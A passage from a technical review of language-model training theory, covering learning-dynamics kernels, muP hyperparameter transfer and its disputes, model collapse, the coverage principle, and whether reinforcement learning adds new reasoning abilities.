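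The mechanism explains a known failure well, but it does not determine how large the effect will be in a given run. For example, DPO on the Olmo team's fixed pairs improved mathematics scores despite the risk of squeezing.

### A kernel for reinforcement learning

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's framework to reinforcement learning and uses it to score, before the update, how harmful each token in an answer would be.

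*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the kernel into a representation part and a gradient part. A language model turns a text into a list of numbers φ, called the text's features, and multiplies φ by a final matrix W to get the logits. The representation part is the inner product of the features of two texts. The gradient part contains W and depends on how training changes the features.

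If the inner products between features are never negative, the representation part of an update on a rewarded answer raises the sampled token more than any other, on every text the update affects. Features do tend to point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity across 500 prompts was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Tomihari argues that because the model samples likely tokens most often, rewards reinforce its existing preferences and reduce the diversity of its outputs.

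In an experiment that trained Pythia-2.8B with rewards from another model, the entropy of the first token (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) and the diversity of whole answers both fell throughout training. The trained model's advantage over the SFT model shrank when each model could generate more answers and keep the best, which suggests that part of the gain came from concentrating probability on good answers the SFT model could already produce.

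The theoretical argument is weaker than these results because it covers only one sampled answer at a time. If every answer earned the same reward, the updates would cancel on average, because likely tokens get smaller pushes in exact proportion to how often the model samples them. Diversity therefore falls only if likely answers earn above-average rewards, or if a limited sample over-represents some answers by chance.

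### A regression model of both stages

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, analyse pretraining and post-training in one small model. Each prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w · xᵢ, and the model must find the hidden vector w. Their network is a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model combine information across a text, without its usual softmax. It improves an estimate ŵ in k steps, which stand for a chain of reasoning:

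ŵ ← ŵ + V S (ŵ − w)

Each step multiplies the error by I + VS, where I is the identity matrix, V contains the trainable weights, and S describes how the inputs in the prompt vary. With long prompts, pretraining brings V close to −Σ₀⁻¹, where Σ₀ is the covariance of the pretraining inputs, so one step removes almost all the error on familiar tasks.

In this model, SFT supplies a correct target for every intermediate step, while the stand-in for reinforcement learning scores only the final estimate. Javanmard and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in leaves out sampling and policy gradients.

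Outcome-based training works best on tasks that pretraining has partly covered. Suppose the input's variance along one direction was 0.1 in pretraining and is 1.1 in the new task. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1.1/0.1 = −10, so three steps make it a thousand times larger, and training on the final answer starts with very large gradients. If the variance had instead risen from 2 to 3, the factor would be 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, and three steps would cut the error to an eighth.

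SFT does not have this instability, because it corrects each step separately. Its solution fits the demonstrations and otherwise stays as close as possible to the pretrained weights. The most useful demonstrations are the ones the pretrained model does poorly on. Adding more demonstrations can hurt if they also vary weakly in directions the model had already learned in pretraining, because fitting that variation overwrites good weights.

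A 12-layer nonlinear transformer with 9.5 million weights showed a similar pattern. As the number of SFT prompts grew, test loss fell and then rose, while training on final answers kept improving. The comparison used 100 steps of SFT and 12,000 steps of training on final answers, so the schedules may account for some of the difference. The solvable model also gives no way to convert its best number of prompts into a dataset size for a language model.

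### Coverage of the six requirements

The table compares these models against the six requirements for a theory of the whole sequence. "Fixed kernel" means linearized fine-tuning with K held at its pretrained value.

| Requirement | Deep linear network | Fixed kernel | Kernel for reinforcement learning | In-context regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured starting weights | Yes, if stages share modes | Yes, K comes from the pretrained model | Yes, K comes from the current model | Yes, by formula |
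| Change of objective | New targets, same loss | Yes, through the loss gradient | Reward objective only | Yes, but no real rewards |
| Policy-dependent data | No | No | Yes, for one step | Own reasoning steps, no sampling |
| Tie to the predecessor | Early stopping | Early stopping or weight penalty | KL penalty | SFT stays near the starting weights |
| Small, reused datasets | Fit to training data only | Yes | No | Yes, for SFT |
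| Effects that appear in a later stage | Yes, faster learning | Only through the outputs | Not analysed | Yes, stability of outcome training |

The fixed kernel fails most clearly on the last row. If K is constant, an earlier stage can change the outputs the next stage starts from, but not how strongly training on one example affects another. SFT could still help reinforcement learning by making correct answers more frequent, but not by building features that make later examples easier to learn from. In the mode equation, pretraining from 0.001 to 0.1 multiplies the kernel by a hundred, a change that a fixed kernel leaves out.

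Long runs are also difficult to describe with linear models. The evidence for linear fine-tuning comes mainly from classification with small models, and Malladi and colleagues used only a few dozen examples per class. Their kernel for Adam covers only early training, and they cite concurrent work that found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

Tomihari recomputes the kernel at every step instead of assuming it stays constant. This describes each step more accurately but requires access to the model at that step. Predicting a whole run from its starting checkpoint would also require an equation for how the kernel changes, which the analysis does not provide.

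## Infinite-width theory and the transfer of hyperparameters

Developers can choose a learning rate without predicting a whole training run if they know how the best rate changes with model size. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers fix before training, like the batch size or the scale of the initial weights. Trying many values on a large model is too expensive, so developers would like to tune a small model and reuse the result, which is called hyperparameter transfer. The maximal update parametrization (muP, or μP in most papers) is a set of rules for transfer between models of different widths. It came from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks and is probably the clearest case of a theory of training being used in practice at large scale.

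### How far one Adam step moves an activation

Consider a hidden layer with n inputs x₁ to xₙ, each with a typical size of 1. Each of the layer's outputs, or activations, is a weighted sum:

hᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ

The initial weights are random with variance 1/n, so each term has a typical size of 1/√n. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is only about √n times as large as one term. This gives hᵢ a typical size of 1 at any width.

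The changes from a training step do not cancel in this way. The gradient for weight Wᵢⱼ is gᵢxⱼ, where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to hᵢ. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so every weight moves by about η, against the sign of gᵢxⱼ. Multiplying that movement by xⱼ gives −η sign(gᵢ)|xⱼ|, which has the same sign for every j. The change in the activation is therefore

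Δhᵢ ≈ −η sign(gᵢ)(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

and its size is about ηn. To keep this change the same at every width, the learning rate must fall as 1/n.

Suppose a learning rate of 0.0032 works best at width 256. One step then moves an activation by about 0.0032 × 256 = 0.82. At width 4,096, the same rate would move it by about 13, many times the size of the activation, and training would probably diverge. Dividing the rate by 16 gives 0.0002 and brings the change back to 0.82.

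Other layers need other rules. The embedding layer turns each token into a list of n numbers by looking up a row in a table. It does not sum over the width, so its learning rate can stay constant. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, compare muP with a standard parametrization that has a single learning rate for all layers. They let that single rate fall as 1/n, because the hidden layers require it. The two sets of rules for Adam then scale as follows:

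| Setting | Standard | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-layer learning rate | 1/n | 1/n |
| Embedding learning rate | 1/n | constant |
| Learning rate of normalization layers | 1/n | constant |
| Variance of initial output weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Factor applied to attention scores | 1/√d | 1/d |

Normalization layers rescale activations one by one, again without summing over the width. An attention score is the inner product of two vectors with d entries. Training tends to align these vectors, so the score grows in proportion to d instead of √d.

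### Lazy and feature-learning limits

The variance of the output weights determines which infinite-width limit a wide network approximates. Suppose a network of width n has output f = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, and training has to change f by 1 through the hidden activations hⱼ. If the weights aⱼ have a typical size of 1/√n, each activation only needs to move by 1/√n, because n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. That movement is 0.06 at width 256, 0.016 at width 4,096 and zero at infinite width. In this limit, called the lazy limit, the output still changes during training, but the hidden features and the neural tangent kernel stay constant.

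With output weights of size 1/n, as in muP, every activation has to move by about 1 at any width n. The features therefore change even in an infinitely wide network. This is called the feature-learning or rich limit. The output starts close to zero, since n random terms of size 1/n add up to only about 1/√n.

Simon and colleagues report that every way of scaling a network with width leads to one of these two limits, unless training explodes or does nothing. They also reproduce an experiment that trains a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three target directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved. So a network of ordinary width can be lazy if its output scale is large. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and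 Kahn (2026) note that practical networks are often far from the lazy limit, and that adapting the features can greatly reduce the data a network needs when its initial kernel suits the task poorly.

Using infinite networks to set the learning rate of finite ones relies on what Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis, which says that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinite ones, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. If so, finite size should save memory and computing time but usually worsen performance. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They would consider it false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

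One experiment fits the hypothesis well. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained four-layer language models of widths from 256 to 32,768 with the same muP settings. At almost every point in training, a wider model's loss was no higher than a narrower one's. The exception was a brief period around 100 million tokens, which they attribute to noise because they ran each model only once. Under the standard parametrization, wider models sometimes did worse.

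Infinite width alone is an incomplete idealisation. An infinitely large network can fit every example in a fixed dataset, so Simon and colleagues think theorists will probably need limits in which data and model size grow together. In compute-optimal training, the number of tokens grows with the number of weights, which at fixed depth grows as the square of the width. Going from width 256 to 4,096 at a fixed batch size therefore takes 256 times as many steps, but the derivation of muP assumes a fixed number of steps.

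### Small proxies for large models

Yang and colleagues turned the theory into a tuning method in 2022. They had observed that the best learning rate of a small image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 under the standard parametrization, but stayed nearly constant under muP. Their method applies muP to the large model, tunes a small version of it, and copies the tuned hyperparameters to the large model.

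In a translation test, they tuned a model with 4 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 40 million. With the same amount of computation, the median quality score was 35.33, compared with 35.00 when they tuned the larger model directly. Copying settings under the standard parametrization made training diverge. For BERT-large, a model with 350 million weights that fills in masked words, they tuned a smaller model with 13 million. The tuning took as much computation as pretraining BERT-large once, and the transferred settings lowered the test loss from 1.731 to 1.683.

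The largest test used the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, with a width of 4,096. The proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million weights, and tuning it took 7% of the compute used to pretrain the large model. The resulting model outperformed the original and came close to a version of GPT-3 twice its size. It also had a slightly lower validation loss than a retrained baseline, 1.98 against 2.03, but that comparison is not clean because the baseline used lower numerical precision and, by mistake, a different attention variant.

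Transfer worked for the learning rate and its schedule, but Yang and colleagues did not expect it for settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, because these depend on the amount of data as well as the model. They also suggested minimums for the proxy model, including a width of about 256 and 5,000 training steps.

Several developers have since adopted the method. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Cohere and the Falcon team among those whose published training recipes use a variant of muP. It also reports that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4 and that configuration files suggest Grok-2 used muP. GPT-4 plausibly used a similar method, but the only evidence is that its technical report cites *Tensor Programs V*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI.

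Adoption of muP is also far from universal. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA tuned its Nemotron-H models separately at each size. It describes the Falcon-H1 recipe as a joint search over 35 multipliers, intended more for stability and performance than for transfer, so whether Falcon-H1 counts as using muP depends partly on how loosely one defines a variant. The Olmo team also chose a higher peak learning rate for its larger model, which is hard to reconcile with a simple 1/n rule.

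### Extensions beyond width

Current models differ from the ones in the original theory in depth, attention and sometimes the whole layer design. Depth causes difficulty because every layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. If 64 layers each add a vector of size 1, the total has a size of about 8 when the vectors point in unrelated directions and 64 when they point in the same direction. Dividing each vector by the square root of the depth keeps the total near 1 in the first case, while the second case requires dividing by the depth itself.

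Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which of the two infinite-depth limits matters more, though the limits lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers. CompleteP, a 2025 extension of muP to depth and weight decay, divides by the depth. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also derives the 1/n rule, but from a condition on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a square hidden layer, the spectral norms of the initial weights and of each update must not change with width. An Adam update in which all the signs agree has a norm of ηn, so the learning rate η must scale as 1/n. Because the condition concerns only the size of the update, it can also provide rules for newer optimizers such as Muon.

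Chickering and colleagues needed the new condition for grouped-query attention, in which r query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Ordinary muP passed the usual test, called a coordinate check, in which developers confirm that activations change by similar amounts at different sizes. The best learning rate nevertheless failed to transfer. The change in a layer's output has two parts:

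Δh = ΔW x + W Δx

If ΔW is too small, the change Δx from earlier layers can still give Δh a normal size and hide the error. Checking the weight matrices directly revealed it. The corrected learning rate for keys and values is proportional to (1 + √r)/(2n), which is 50% higher than the ordinary hidden-layer rate when four queries share a key (r = 4). Even with this correction, transfer across different values of r was noisy, and Chickering and colleagues advise caution.

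Seo and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in hybrids, which combine attention with state-space layers that carry information forward in a running state. Some operations in these layers fall outside the theory behind muP, and every parametrization failed the coordinate check. Learning rates still transferred under plain muP, with the same best base rate at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024 in all seven architectures tested. Under rules derived specifically for state-space layers, the best rate drifted in all six architectures that contained such layers. Seo and colleagues attribute this to Adam, which already evens out the step sizes of different components, so that a further correction does harm.

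The main width comparison ran for 2,000 steps on a small corpus and tested learning rates about a factor of three apart, so it could have missed small shifts in the best learning rate. Further tests on models with up to 1.24 billion weights, together with the grouped-query result, suggest that passing a coordinate check is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) combined recent muP rules for this design with rules for depth, weight decay and longer training. Their comparison of this combination with a simpler alternative became part of a dispute about muP.

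### The dispute over why transfer works

muP differs from the standard parametrization in four ways, which gives 16 possible combinations. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all of them on language models with widths from 128 to 2,048, each trained for 10,000 steps with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. For each combination they fitted the final loss as a function of the width n and the logarithm of the learning rate, ν:

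L(ν; n) = L∞ + A n^(−α) + ½ C n^γ (ν − ν∞ − B n^(−β))²

The term A n^(−α) is the loss that more width could still remove, B n^(−β) is the gap between the best rate at width n and its limit ν∞, and C n^γ is the penalty for missing the best rate. If a developer uses ν∞ at width n, the extra loss as a fraction of A n^(−α) scales as n^κ, with κ = α − 2β + γ. If κ is negative, this fraction shrinks as width grows.

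By this measure, transfer was robust in both parametrizations, and their limiting losses were similar. However, the standard parametrization had much noisier loss curves and fitted the formula with about three times the error. Changing only its embedding learning rate made it match muP on all three measures. Slowing the embedding layer in muP brought the instabilities back. When Kalra and Barkeshli did this early in a run, a loss gap of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 remained at the end.

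Yang and colleagues had already pointed out that a lower global learning rate would leave word embeddings almost untrained in wide models. The new result is that this effect accounts for nearly all of muP's advantage, at least in this setting. It is not evidence against the 1/n rule for hidden layers, since both sides of the comparison used it. The models had at most about 1 billion weights and a fixed depth, and each configuration ran once on one dataset.

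Kosson and colleagues question the derivation of the 1/n rule. They write the relative change in a layer's output as the relative change in its weights multiplied by an alignment ratio, which measures how much better the update lines up with the inputs than the existing weights do. muP assumes this ratio grows as √n. In the example above, the first step changes a typical weight by 5.1% at width 256 and by 1.3% at width 4,096. Multiplying these changes by the assumed alignment ratios of 16 and 64 gives a relative output change of 0.82 at both widths.

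The derivation is exact for a single example, whose update is a multiple of its own input. When the batch is large relative to the width, the update combines many inputs and aligns less closely with each. In measurements on Llama-style models, the ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow models need the same relative weight change, so muP makes the wide model's updates too small.

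Weight decay can correct this. AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the decay coefficient. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth from updates, and the relative change per step settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ). Dividing η by 16 alone cuts that value by a factor of four, but also multiplying λ by 16 keeps it the same at every width. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well only when λ was raised in this way, which they call independent weight decay. They argue that muP mainly slows the early updates of wide models, and that a stronger warmup, the period in which the learning rate rises to its peak, could largely replace muP.

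Kalra and Barkeshli agree only in part. In their runs, weight decay made the loss more predictable but could not fix an unstable parametrization, and hyperparameters transferred without it under the most stable parametrizations. Seo and colleagues also found that removing weight decay hardly changed the loss, though they acknowledge that 2,000 steps is too few for its effect to build up. The two explanations are compatible because one concerns the stability of the embedding layer and the other concerns the size of hidden-layer updates later in a long run.

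The comparison by Zhou and colleagues raises a more practical doubt. They trained models with between 0.55 and 3 billion weights under the standard parametrization and fitted the best learning rate as a function of the number of weights N and training tokens D:

η = 38.4588 N^(−0.2219) D^(−0.3509)

Doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the amount of training data lowers it by about 22%. The original muP rules have no term for the amount of data. When Zhou and colleagues trained models with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, the fitted learning rate gave consistently better scores on two broad knowledge tests than the extended version of muP did.

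This shows that muP is not always the best tool, but not why. The muP settings came from a proxy trained on about 200 billion tokens, and a separate rule extended them to 500 billion. That rule may have caused some of the loss in quality. The fitted law is also not guaranteed to hold far outside the range of the data.

Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from giving the embedding layer its own learning rate, which seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli. The disagreement may be due to initialization, since Kalra and Barkeshli started with embedding entries of typical size 1 and Zhou and colleagues with entries of 0.02. A step of 0.0003 changes an entry of size 1 by 0.03% and an entry of size 0.02 by 1.5%, so a low global learning rate slows the larger embeddings far more.

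Proofs cover much simpler cases. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate transfers across widths, for deep linear networks trained by plain gradient descent. In such a network, the loss after a given number of steps is a polynomial in the learning rate, so the best rate can be tracked as the width grows. Hayou expects the result to extend to nonlinear networks and other optimizers, but expects those proofs to need different methods. Simon and colleagues cite this and related work as evidence that a few properties of the network's spectrum settle quickly as width increases and largely determine the best hyperparameters. The existence of an infinite-width limit does not by itself explain why a narrow proxy is good enough, but this would.

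### Transfer to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The experiments above all trained models from random weights. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned their BERT models, and BERT-large improved from 86.3 to 87.0 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another. But they transferred only the pretraining settings and used standard procedures for fine-tuning. They warn that their method may not be sufficient for fine-tuning on small datasets, where the training loss poorly predicts performance on new examples.

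The derivation suggests that a sudden large step is more dangerous in a wider model at any stage, including SFT, because the coherent sum over n inputs does not depend on the weights being random. But if the measurements by Kosson and colleagues apply, the alignment ratio no longer depends on width by the end of pretraining, so the assumption behind the 1/n rule has already failed when SFT starts. New data could raise the ratio again for a while. Without measurements at the start of SFT, we can't tell from the theory whether the best learning rate should fall with width or stay the same.

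To train a low-rank adapter, the developer freezes a pretrained n × n matrix and trains two thin matrices beside it. Matrix A maps n inputs to r numbers, and matrix B maps those r numbers to n outputs, where r might be 16. Each output of A sums over n terms and each output of B sums over r, so by the same reasoning as before, the learning rate for A should fall as 1/n and the rate for B should not depend on n. A single rate for both would become too high for A or too low for B as models grow. This argument relies on the size of the first steps, so the best rates for a full run could differ.

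Reinforcement learning also breaks the assumption that models of different widths train on the same data. If a small proxy model solves a problem once in 50 attempts and a large model solves it half the time, a group of eight answers will contain a success about 15% of the time for the proxy and almost always for the large model. Adam can compensate for differences in gradient size, but not for successful answers the proxy never sampled. A learning rate tuned on the proxy would therefore suit a different mixture of problems from the one the large model learns from. With penalties or early stopping, the best rate also depends on how far the developer wants the policy to move.

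### What muP leaves unpredicted

muP tells a developer how to rescale the learning rate but not what loss the large model will reach. Yang and colleagues explain why the method could not be useful otherwise. If the proxy were wide enough for its loss to match that of the large model, there would be no reason to train the large one. Transfer is useful because the best settings stop changing at a width where the loss is still improving. Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle in 2022, and the later work on spectra is a partial answer.

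The rules do not predict abilities either. In the GPT-3 comparison, the transferred model had a lower validation loss than the retrained baseline but did not score higher on every test. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it scored higher with no worked examples in the prompt (73.5 against 70.8) but lower with several (74.7 against 77.1). On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, it scored higher with several examples (72.4 against 66.4). The differences in attention and precision may have contributed to these results.

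The derivation is even further from covering a model's behaviour. Its quantities are widths, step sizes and the alignment between updates and inputs. Two datasets could have identical values for all of these but teach a model opposite answers to the same question, and muP would then give the same learning rate for both.

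## Mathematical models of learning from self-generated data

The theories covered so far mostly assume that the training data are fixed, and describe how training moves towards the minimum of the loss those data define. When a model generates its own training data, each update changes the distribution that the next batch comes from, so training no longer heads towards a fixed minimum. The outcome then depends on whether anything selects among the model's samples.

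### Training on unselected samples

Suppose a model generates text and then trains on all of it by next-token prediction. The data match the model's own probabilities on average, so the expected update is zero. Sampling noise still moves the weights, and its effects accumulate.

If a normal distribution is repeatedly fitted by maximum likelihood to 100 samples from the previous fit, its expected variance falls by 1% per generation. The variance estimate is too low on average because it measures spread around the samples' own mean, which lies slightly closer to them than the true mean does. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value.

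The mean also drifts, and after 100 generations its variance across independent runs is 63% of the original variance, so each run ends with a narrow distribution in a different place. Correcting the variance estimate for bias keeps the average variance across runs at 100% of the original, but only because the variance grows in a few runs. In a typical run it still falls to about 36%.

Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse. Rare outputs are the most likely to disappear. A response with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, and if it is absent, a model that copies the observed frequencies can never produce it again. Language models don't assign a probability of exactly zero, and they share weights across prompts, so the calculation shows how they could lose rare outputs but doesn't predict how quickly.

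One reply to the collapse argument is that developers can keep old data. If each generation adds its 100 samples to a pool and fits the whole pool, the kth fit lowers the expected variance by a fraction 1/(100k²), because the new samples are a shrinking part of the data. These reductions never total more than about 1.6%, however many generations follow, but the dataset keeps growing.

Another response is to filter the samples for correctness. Suppose a filter accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. Refitting the model to the accepted answers multiplies its odds of a correct answer by ten, so a model that starts at 20% correct reaches 71% after one round and 96% after two. The filter supplies information that the model's own samples lack. However, it does not preserve variety among correct answers, because the relative frequencies of two different solutions that both pass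 still drift from round to round.

### Reward and the time to learn

Reinforcement learning applies this kind of selection at every step, and its speed depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds. For a policy with one correct answer, one wrong answer and a single logit θ, the probability of the correct answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and dp/dθ = p(1 − p).

SFT on the correct answer increases log p, whose derivative with respect to θ is 1 − p. The policy gradient increases the expected reward, which is p itself, with derivative p(1 − p). If θ moves along these derivatives in small steps, then

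SFT: dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

Policy gradient: dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

The extra factor of p is the sampling factor from the earlier three-answer example. Integrating from a starting value p₀ to 1/2 gives the time to learn:

SFT: T = ln[(1 − p₀)/p₀] + 2 − 1/(1 − p₀)

Policy gradient: T = 2 ln[(1 − p₀)/p₀] + (1 − 2p₀)/[p₀(1 − p₀)]

| Starting probability | SFT | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13 |
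| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.000001 | 14.8 | about 1,000,000 |

Time is measured in units of one over the learning rate. For rare answers, the SFT time grows with the logarithm of 1/p₀, while the policy-gradient time grows with 1/p₀. The comparison assumes that someone can supply a correct demonstration, but people often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one.

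With finite samples, the wait consists of groups of answers that contain no success and so provide no training signal. At a success probability of p = 0.001, this is true of more than 99% of groups of eight. Larger groups reduce the number of steps but do not much reduce the total number of samples. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the base model already produces, which may partly explain why pretraining loss helps predict later results in the chess-playing models.

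### What pretraining has to supply

Average loss is a poor guide to how well a model covers rare correct answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a more specific measure, the coverage profile. It is the probability that a response y drawn from the data distribution π satisfies

π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

where π̂ is the pretrained model and N is a number of sampling attempts. Despite the name, a low value is good, because the profile counts the responses that the model underweights by a factor of N or more.

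Suppose four answers are equally common in the data, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01. The model underweights the last answer by a factor of 25. The coverage profile is 0.25 at N = 10 and zero at N = 50, so 50 attempts are enough to make up for the error. The KL divergence from the data to the model is 0.65. It averages the logarithms of the same ratios, so the same value could come from an error in one answer or in many.

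Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates N answers and a reward function picks the best. When the reward is correctness, the success rate is pass@N. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary", and the two-answer equation is one reason to think so.

A low KL divergence also guarantees coverage, but only weakly. The profile at N is at most KL/ln(N/e), and a response's KL divergence adds up over its tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token response has a KL divergence of 10, and lowering the bound to 0.1 would take more than 10⁴³ samples.

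Their main theorem gives a much better bound for the model with the highest likelihood on its training data. The bound does not depend explicitly on response length, and part of it shrinks as 1/ln N. This is because each training example that a model underweights by a factor of N lowers its log-likelihood by ln N relative to the true distribution, so a model with many such examples is unlikely to have the highest likelihood. Responses absent from the training data can make the KL divergence infinite while hardly affecting coverage. For example, if an answer with a probability of 1% never appears, a model that copies the observed frequencies has infinite KL divergence but a coverage profile of only 0.01.

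The checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence may not have the best coverage. In a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage got worse. Selecting checkpoints through a tournament that compared their coverage gave better pass@N than selecting the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly. It also concerns coverage of the data, not of the later task. If only 10% of the relevant responses in the data are correct, an uncovered share of ε in the data can become an error of 10ε on the task. The results for actual gradient descent apply only to a model with frozen features. In that model, coverage under plain gradient descent can worsen with response length, and normalising the gradients removes the problem.

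### The dispute over new abilities

If reinforcement learning only uses what a model already produces, it may not add any abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts per problem before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

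During one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities remain bounded by their base models'. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, since the base model solved 25 of the hardest problems in one mathematics set, and a manual check found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

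Training on reasoning written by a stronger model instead raised pass@k throughout the range. This fits the two-answer equations, in which SFT can quickly raise the probability of answers the model almost never samples.

The best-known reply is *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which reports that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProRL's gains as largest where the base model's coverage was low, and its own results broadly agree.

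Training time may explain part of the disagreement. If a base model solves a problem with probability 0.001, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the problem usually counts as solvable. But that problem needs about 80 times as much policy-gradient training as one that starts at 0.1. A short run would raise the success rate on the easier problem and barely change it on the harder one.

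The two-answer model cannot explain why pass@k falls, because p never decreases in it. A fall requires competition among several answers or interference from other prompts. The claim that the base model is an upper bound is meaningful only for a given sampling budget, because a softmax policy gives every response some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even sampling random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and they leave open whether much longer training or multi-turn interaction would change the result.

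### Competition between strategies

Cheng and colleagues built a model in which coverage can move in either direction. The policy first chooses a strategy z from a fixed library and then writes an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

Each part is a softmax over linear functions of frozen features. The main theorem assumes that the feature vectors of different training prompts are perpendicular, that the features can separate correct from wrong answers, and that learning follows the exact gradient in very small steps. A KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, and the theorem describes the limit as training converges and the penalty approaches zero.

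Training on a prompt x affects a new prompt x′ through their feature overlap:

c(x′, x) = φ(x′) · φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖²

A strategy's total on x′ is the sum of the overlaps between x′ and all the training prompts on which that strategy is valid. In the limit, only the strategies with the highest total remain on x′, in their original proportions to one another.

Suppose the base model uses algebra, enumeration and symmetry on x′ with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the two training prompts have overlaps of 0.5 and 0.3. Algebra and symmetry work on both prompts, for a total overlap of 0.8, while enumeration works only on the first, for a total of 0.5. After training, the probabilities are 0.86, 0 and 0.14. The success rate on x′ rises from 10% to 14% if x′ requires symmetry, but falls from 30% to zero if it requires enumeration, even though enumeration earned rewards on one training prompt.

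A coverage theorem extends this to a whole benchmark, assuming that every valid strategy leads to a correct answer. Pass@N falls when training eliminates all valid strategies on enough prompts that the base model could solve within N attempts. It rises when training raises the success rate on enough prompts from well below 1/N to well above it. For example, if the base model's success rate is above 0.29% on at least 95% of prompts, and training removes every valid strategy on at least 20% of prompts, pass@1,024 falls by more than ten percentage points.

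In the model, training on easier prompts can also avoid the long wait for a rare success. With one training prompt, each change in the log-odds of its valid strategies produces c times that change on x′. Suppose the same strategies work on both prompts and c = 1. Raising their probability from 0.1 to 0.9 on the training prompt then raises it from 0.001 to 0.075 on x′. By the two-answer equation, this takes about 27 units of time, while training on x′ directly takes nearly 1,000 for the same increase.

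### Tests on Qwen and Gemma

The experiments trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. The tests included two sets of competition problems and BoxNet, a planning task about moving boxes to their targets. Scores are percentages:

| Model and test | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, after | Pass@1,024, before | Pass@1,024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
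| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

Qwen's AIME reversals are weak evidence. Each set has only 30 problems, the change comes from two problems per set, and three of those four changes depend on one to three correct answers out of 1,024. The BoxNet results are more convincing. Gemma solved one BoxNet problem in none of 1,024 attempts before training and in 749 afterwards, even though it trained only on mathematics.

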